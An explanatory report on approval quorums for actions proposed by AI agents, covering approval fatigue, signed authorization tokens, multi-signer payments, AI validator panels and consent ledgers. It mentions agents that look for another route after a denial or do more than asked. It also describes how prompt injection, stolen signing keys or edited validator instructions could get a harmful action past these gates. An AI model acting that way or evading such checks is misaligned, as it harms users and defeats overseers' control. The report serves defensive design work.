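Recording both answers before any discussion has a precedent in forensic work. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* describes a firearms section in which a manager reviews both examiners' conclusions before the two compare results. *Blind testing in firearms* reports that managers there chose only one case a month for blind verification. That may be enough to monitor quality, but in most cases the verifier still knows the first answer. Article 14(5) requires separate verification of every match that the deployer wants to act on.

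The known non-matches address automation bias, because verifiers can no longer assume that the software has found the right person. They also let the deployer measure directly how often verifiers catch errors. The FBI considered a similar method with decoy fingerprints, but its staff found them difficult and time-consuming to prepare. Decoy faces should be easier to produce, since the software can search a collection of photos of known people for lookalikes.

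A deployer might try to comply with much less, for example by having the operator click "confirm" and then call over a colleague to do the same. A regulator or court could reasonably decide that the colleague has not "separately verified" the match. Two confirmations logged a few seconds apart would be a good reason to investigate.

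## Quorums of people and AI models for actions proposed by AI agents

An AI agent is software that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions, such as editing files, sending emails or changing a company's cloud servers. Many agents stop before a risky action and wait for a person to approve it. Someone working with an agent can face hundreds of these requests in one session, and few people will read them all carefully. Developers have therefore proposed quorums in which several people, other software or other AI models supply the approvals.

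### Why one person usually approves

Most agents work for one user, through that user's accounts. The user is the natural approver because they know the task and are often at the keyboard. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, the company's programming agent originally asked the user by default before changing any file or running any system command.

Identity standards also favor a single approver. South (2025) explains in *Identity Management for Agentic AI*, a paper for the OpenID Foundation, that the usual standards for letting software act on someone's behalf assume an individual user, and that no popular protocol supports an agent shared by a team. A company that wants two people to approve an agent's actions therefore probably has to build the quorum itself.

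An attacker can hide instructions in a web page or email that an agent reads (prompt injection), and the agent may then request something its user never wanted. Agents can also look for another route when someone denies them permission, as *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, points out. For example, a user who refuses a deletion command may next get a request to run a script that deletes the same files.

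### Approval fatigue

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" so often that they stop paying close attention. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97% of the agent's permission prompts. The rate doesn't prove fatigue, because most commands are probably harmless. If 3% were harmful and users refused exactly those, they would also approve 97%.

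A test with dangerous commands is better evidence. Hyrax, a blog that summarizes Anthropic's data, reports that human testers blocked 143 of 1,053 such commands (13.6%). They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. A second tired reviewer would add little. If two people each blocked 13.6% of the commands independently, and either could stop a command, together they would block about 25%. Late in a session, when each blocks about 5%, they would block about 10%.

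Anthropic's automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same dangerous commands, or 89%, and let 116 through. In August 2026 the company made auto mode, in which Claude makes the permission decisions and automatic safeguards check actions before they run, the default on several of its plans. Auto mode is still a single-approver gate, with software as the approver. Anthropic was testing its own product, so an independent repeat would be valuable.

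*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1% in earlier reviews to 36.8% in later ones, and the share of reviews in which they requested changes fell from 11.2% to 5.6%. This is consistent with fatigue, but the code may also have improved. The study compared agents reviewed by the same people, which could reveal an improvement in one agent but not a similar improvement in all of them.

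Fatigue can also lead people to turn the gate off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the agent's actions were approved automatically, and in 31, the prompt gave the user too little information (some reports involved both problems). For example, a prompt to run a setup script looks routine, but the script can contain any command. Adding a second approver does not fix this lack of information if that person sees only the same prompt.

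### Choosing which actions need several reviewers

One answer to fatigue is to ask people less often. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends matching the approval to the risk:

- no approval for actions that only read data
- one reviewer for low-risk changes
- stricter approval for higher-risk actions, such as payments, deletions and messages to outsiders

Under AWS's guidance, stricter approval can mean several reviewers, a single reviewer, or confirmation through a separate channel. A company can therefore follow the guidance and still let one person approve the deletion of its backups. Letting agents read freely is also risky, because an agent may read a confidential file and later send its contents elsewhere.

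The program that rates the risk of each request becomes part of the gate, because an attacker who gets a deletion rated as low-risk needs to deceive only one reviewer, or none. AWS advises companies to rate requests with fixed rules, since text that the agent has read could cause a language model to give a low rating. A model may suggest a rating, but the fixed rules must check it.

AWS also lets reviewers approve a routine kind of action once, so that later requests of that kind need no approval. It advises companies to limit each such permission to a specific command or resource and to keep it revocable. A permission for every future deletion would remove the gate for deletions.

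In one of the AWS designs, reviewers use an approval application that holds the credentials needed to let the agent continue. Anyone who controls this application could let the agent continue without any reviewer's approval, no matter how many approvals the policy requires.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, a May 2026 survey, found that screening requests by risk was the only approach claimed to offer both low fatigue and high security, and that no product used it. Auto mode now looks like an exception. *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulated several approval policies and concluded that asking less often helps only if the remaining prompts cover the actions that matter. The simulation relied on an assumed model of fatigue, so it supports this principle but does not establish how many prompts are too many.

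### Several people signing for one task

Suppose a company requires two managers to approve any task that may delete backups. *HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026) proposes a protocol for proving that people authorized what an agent does. A person's authorization becomes a signed token that contains their identity, a description of the task, its limits and an expiry time. Each agent that passes the task on adds an entry, with a signature that covers everything before it. The program that performs the final action, such as deleting the backups, can then check the whole chain without contacting a central server.

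The current version, 0.1, lets two managers authorize a task in sequence, with the first issuing a token and the second issuing another that refers to it. Version 0.2 is meant to support M-of-N signing, which lets members of a human quorum sign without waiting for each other.

This would make it easier to keep the managers' judgments separate. But Dalugoda plans to use threshold signatures, so a protocol meant to show who authorized an action would need a separate record of who signed.

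Another weakness is that, in version 0.1, the token issuer's key signs the entries for all the agents, so an entry proves that the issuer recorded a step but not that a particular agent took it. If the company also used one key to issue both managers' tokens, anyone with that key could forge both approvals. Dalugoda plans to give agents their own keys in version 0.2.

Even with separate keys, the managers approve a task rather than each action. They might both sign "free up space on the backup server" without ever seeing which files the agent wants to delete. Tokens last 24 hours by default, although Dalugoda recommends minutes where security matters more. HDP records the limits people set but relies on other software to enforce them. This gap matters because participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* described agents that stayed within their permissions but did more than they were asked to do.

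### A payment that the agent must also sign

*Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) proposes a payment standard in which an underwriter, who insures the user against loss, can be one of the approvers. In the paper's example, a user asks his AI assistant to have $10 exchanged for Canadian dollars by another company's agent, which needs the money first. The underwriter offers to insure the $10 for a premium of $0.20 and requires the other company's agent to put up $1 as collateral.

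Let A mean that the assistant has signed, U that the underwriter has approved and H that the human has signed. The approval rule is:

A and (U or H)

If Andy makes the request himself, either he or the underwriter can approve it alone (1-of-2). If the assistant makes it, the assistant and one of the other two must sign. Hua and colleagues call this 2-of-3 with the assistant as a mandatory signer. Andy and the underwriter can't release the money without the assistant's signature, although they could in an ordinary 2-of-3 quorum.

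If each party independently has a 5% chance of being compromised, an attacker has a 0.49% chance of satisfying this rule, compared with 0.73% for an ordinary 2-of-3 quorum. But the assistant is the party most exposed to prompt injection. If the attacker already controls it, the chance rises to 9.75%, the same as in an ordinary 2-of-3 quorum with one dishonest member.

The money moves only if a second condition holds: either the underwriter has agreed to insure the payment and Andy has paid the premium, or Andy has explicitly accepted the full risk. Even if the assistant and the underwriter are both compromised, Andy still has to act before the money moves, but he may pay a $0.20 premium without checking where the $10 is going.

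Andy can release the money alone if he makes the request himself, declines the insurance and accepts the risk. This is reasonable when the money is his, but if it belongs to his employer, the arrangement is an ordinary single-approver gate.

The underwriter has an unusual reason to check carefully, because it must compensate the user for insured losses. Collateral weakens this reason, and in the pricing model that Hua and colleagues simulate, the required collateral rises with the estimated risk, up to nearly the full payment. The underwriter may therefore have the least to lose on the riskiest payments. Their simulation of 5,000 jobs measured users' losses, the underwriter's finances and the burden of collateral, but not how often an approver would stop a fraudulent payment.

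### AI validators that vote

People are too slow to review every change that an agent proposes to a company's servers. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (He and Yu, 2026) proposes a quorum of AI validators instead. In its example, an agent that must free up disk space finds a backup folder labeled "active". It misunderstands the label and proposes deleting the folder's contents, the database's only usable backups. The agent has permission to delete files, so an ordinary permission check lets the command through.

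Their system would handle the proposal as follows:

1. The agent specifies the exact change and the conditions that must remain true afterwards. It attaches a record of what it read and did.
2. A control system scores the possible consequences and selects a panel of validators. In the test, panels had two, four or seven members.
3. Each validator examines the proposal from an assigned role, such as security auditor or backup reviewer. It runs in isolation and cannot change the servers.
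4. Each validator signs a vote that is valid only for that proposal, that evidence and the current state of the system.
5. A separate gate works out again which validators should have voted, checks their signatures and applies the voting rule. Only then does the change run.

The consequence score R depends on five ratings between 0 and 1. These are the share of the system affected (B), the level of privilege required (P), irreversibility (I), data sensitivity (D) and uncertainty about the evidence (U). With adjustable factors γ, λ and η, the formula is:

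R = 1 − (1 − R₀)(1 − ηU), where R₀ = max(B × P, γI, λD)

Taking the maximum prevents a low rating for one danger from hiding a high rating for another. Suppose a deletion affects few files and has B × P = 0.1, γI = 0.8 and λD = 0.4. Then R₀ is 0.8, and uncertainty of ηU = 0.2 raises the final score to 0.84.

An approval counts in proportion to the validator's weight and the control system's estimate of the approval's reliability. The total must reach a threshold that rises with R, and validators in critical roles can veto the change if the control system rates their rejection as reliable enough. The system also limits the correlation between any two panel members' errors, with a stricter limit for riskier changes.

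### The test of the diverse quorum

He and Yu tested this design on 500 synthetic scenarios covering server management, databases and access rights. They labeled 310 safe, 150 unsafe and 40 ambiguous. They used 100 scenarios to set the validators' weights and other parameters, and held out the other 400 for the test. The main results exclude the test's 30 ambiguous scenarios, which leaves 250 safe and 120 unsafe. They ran each of these five times because a model's output may vary between runs.

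| Method | Unsafe changes approved | Safe changes rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 34.7% | 2.1% |
| One model reviewing its own proposal | 18.5% | 8.7% |
| Quorum from one model family | 21.0% | 6.8% |
| Diverse quorum | 0.3% | 3.1% |

The diverse quorum approved about two of the 600 unsafe trials. The median check time ranged from 1.45 seconds for low-risk changes to 4.12 seconds for high-risk ones.

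If agents proposed 1,000 changes a day and 1% were unsafe, then at the measured rates the diverse quorum would approve about one unsafe change a month and reject about 31 safe ones a day. A tired administrator handling those rejections might begin to override them.

The scenarios are a serious limitation. He and Yu wrote the templates, the validators' instructions and the labeling rules, and both checked the labels. The roles also closely match the dangers in the templates. For example, the panel can include a backup reviewer, and the unsafe scenarios include deleting the only backup. When He and Yu replaced the specialist roles with generic ones, unsafe approvals rose from 0.3% to 14.8%. A company whose dangers do not match the prepared roles might therefore get much worse results.

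The scenarios also came from about a dozen families of templates. He and Yu describe holding out individual scenarios rather than whole families, so the test may have included close variants of scenarios they had used to set the parameters. They calculated the 95% confidence interval for the diverse quorum, 0.0% to 0.8%, as if the scenarios were independent, so it probably understates the uncertainty about new kinds of change.

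The test by He and Yu did not measure the safety of human review, so it cannot show whether people would do better or worse than the validators. It included human review only to compare speed, with an assumed median wait of 12 minutes.

### Weak validators and correlated ones

A quorum of AI models helps less if the models make the same mistakes. If each of two models wrongly approves 10% of unsafe changes, both approve 1% of them when their errors are unrelated, 5.5% when the correlation between their errors is 0.5, and 10% when they always make the same errors. The calculation is the same as for a face verifier who sometimes copies a colleague's answer, with the correlation replacing the rate of copying.

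Correlated errors may not fully explain why the quorum from one model family did so badly, because its validators were also weaker. It used only a compact, fast model, while the diverse panels could also use large general-purpose models from two companies. A quorum from one strong model family would have separated the effects of weakness and correlation much better. The single-model comparison has a similar problem, because an agent that reviews its own proposal may repeat its original mistake. A separate strong model in a specialist role would be a harder test.

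He and Yu's own simulation supports this criticism. They resampled the validators' results while varying how often the validators failed together.

| Correlation between errors | Unsafe changes approved by diverse quorum | Unsafe changes approved by one model family |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 4.9% |
| 0.5 | 0.8% | 13.6% |
| 1 | 8.4% | 21.0% |

The diverse quorum was always safer at the same correlation, so something other than correlation must explain part of its advantage. Stronger models and better-matched roles are plausible explanations. Correlation still matters a great deal, since the diverse quorum's rate rose from 0.1% to 8.4% under full correlation.

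The real correlation is also hard to estimate. The 100 scenarios used to estimate it included only 30 unsafe ones, spread over three technical areas. A validator that fails on 10% of the unsafe scenarios makes about three relevant mistakes, too few to measure how often it fails together with another validator. He and Yu also acknowledge that measuring pairs of models can miss failures that appear only when three or more fail together.

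The unsafe scenarios involve hazardous changes, not attacks on the validators. An attacker could hide instructions in a log that every validator reads. Different models might react differently, but the same text could still deceive several of them. The validators also have no network connection and rely on the control system for information about the servers, so false information from it could mislead them all.

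### Harmless steps with a forbidden result

A quorum that judges each step correctly can still approve a harmful sequence. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who lets an agent send an auditor "summary totals only". Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice data into a report. The agent later asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks normal, so the approver has no obvious reason to refuse.

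Approving the whole plan in advance would not reliably solve this, because the agent may not read the malicious note until after the user approves it. Binding the approval to the exact file and recipient also doesn't help if nobody knows where the file's contents came from.

Hossain and colleagues propose a Cumulative Consent Ledger. A recorder that the agent cannot alter logs each action, and a monitor tracks which files the agent used to make others. For example, before an agent sends a report as an attachment, the approver sees the user's original instruction, the exact action and a sentence explaining that the attachment contains data from raw invoices. The approver can open the records behind this sentence. If records are missing, the monitor marks the result as unknown rather than safe.

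In a test, 80 volunteers each used one of four versions of the approval screen, with 20 volunteers per version. Each volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests.

| What the volunteers saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
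| Details, original instruction and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| Consent ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The ledger contained the same facts as the full log but organized them better, and its additional effect is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, the rate of unsafe approvals was 7.9 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the log (95% interval: 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher). The ledger showed no advantage when the danger depended on a chain of several steps, as volunteers approved 7 of 30 such requests with each.

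Better information may nevertheless help more than a second approver. If two people each independently approved 55% of unsafe requests, both would approve about 30% of them, or more if they tended to make the same mistakes. One person with the ledger approved only 24.2%. But the volunteers took a short test with many unsafe requests, and an employee who sees one unsafe request a month may become much less careful.

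The monitor can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small language models as agents. Blocking reduced the number of malicious runs in which the agents carried out a forbidden action from 110 to 13 out of 240. The number of legitimate tasks they completed fell only from 214 to 206 out of 240. These results depend on the monitor seeing everything. When some records were missing, it detected only 64% of the violations that depended on earlier steps, and the agents completed only 77% of legitimate tasks.

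### Who controls the validators

He and Yu show that no change can bypass their gate if the computer running it, the signing keys and the validator registry are secure. A dishonest administrator may be able to break these assumptions. Anyone who can edit the registry could add validators with keys they control, give an unreliable validator more weight or remove a role that has a veto. Someone who can change the voting thresholds may not need to replace any validators.

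The keys need protection from the control system too. A validator runs in a temporary container that disappears after each vote, so something outside the container has to store the validator's key and supply it for each vote. If the control system does this for every validator, an attacker who takes over that system could sign all the votes. The proposal would then reach the gate with the required number of valid signatures from the right validators, even though none of them had examined it.

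Changing a validator's instructions may be easier, and harder to notice. The signed vote includes the validator's identity and role but not the text of its instructions, so an employee could tell the backup reviewer to approve every deletion without changing its name, role or key. This resembles the unauthorized edit to Grok's prompt, except that a validator has no public users who might notice its strange behavior. A company that supplies one of the models can also change how that model votes by updating it.

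The gate could detect edited instructions if each vote also included the exact model version and a cryptographic fingerprint of the instructions, and if the gate checked both against an approved list. Somebody still has to approve the list, and a quorum of people is well suited to this because changes to the registry, instructions, keys and voting rules should be rare enough for the approvers to read. Each change could require approval from two people outside the team that runs the agents, a one-day delay, and a test of the altered panel on proposals known to be unsafe before the change takes effect. The emergency override that He and Yu recommend for when the validators are unavailable needs similar protection.
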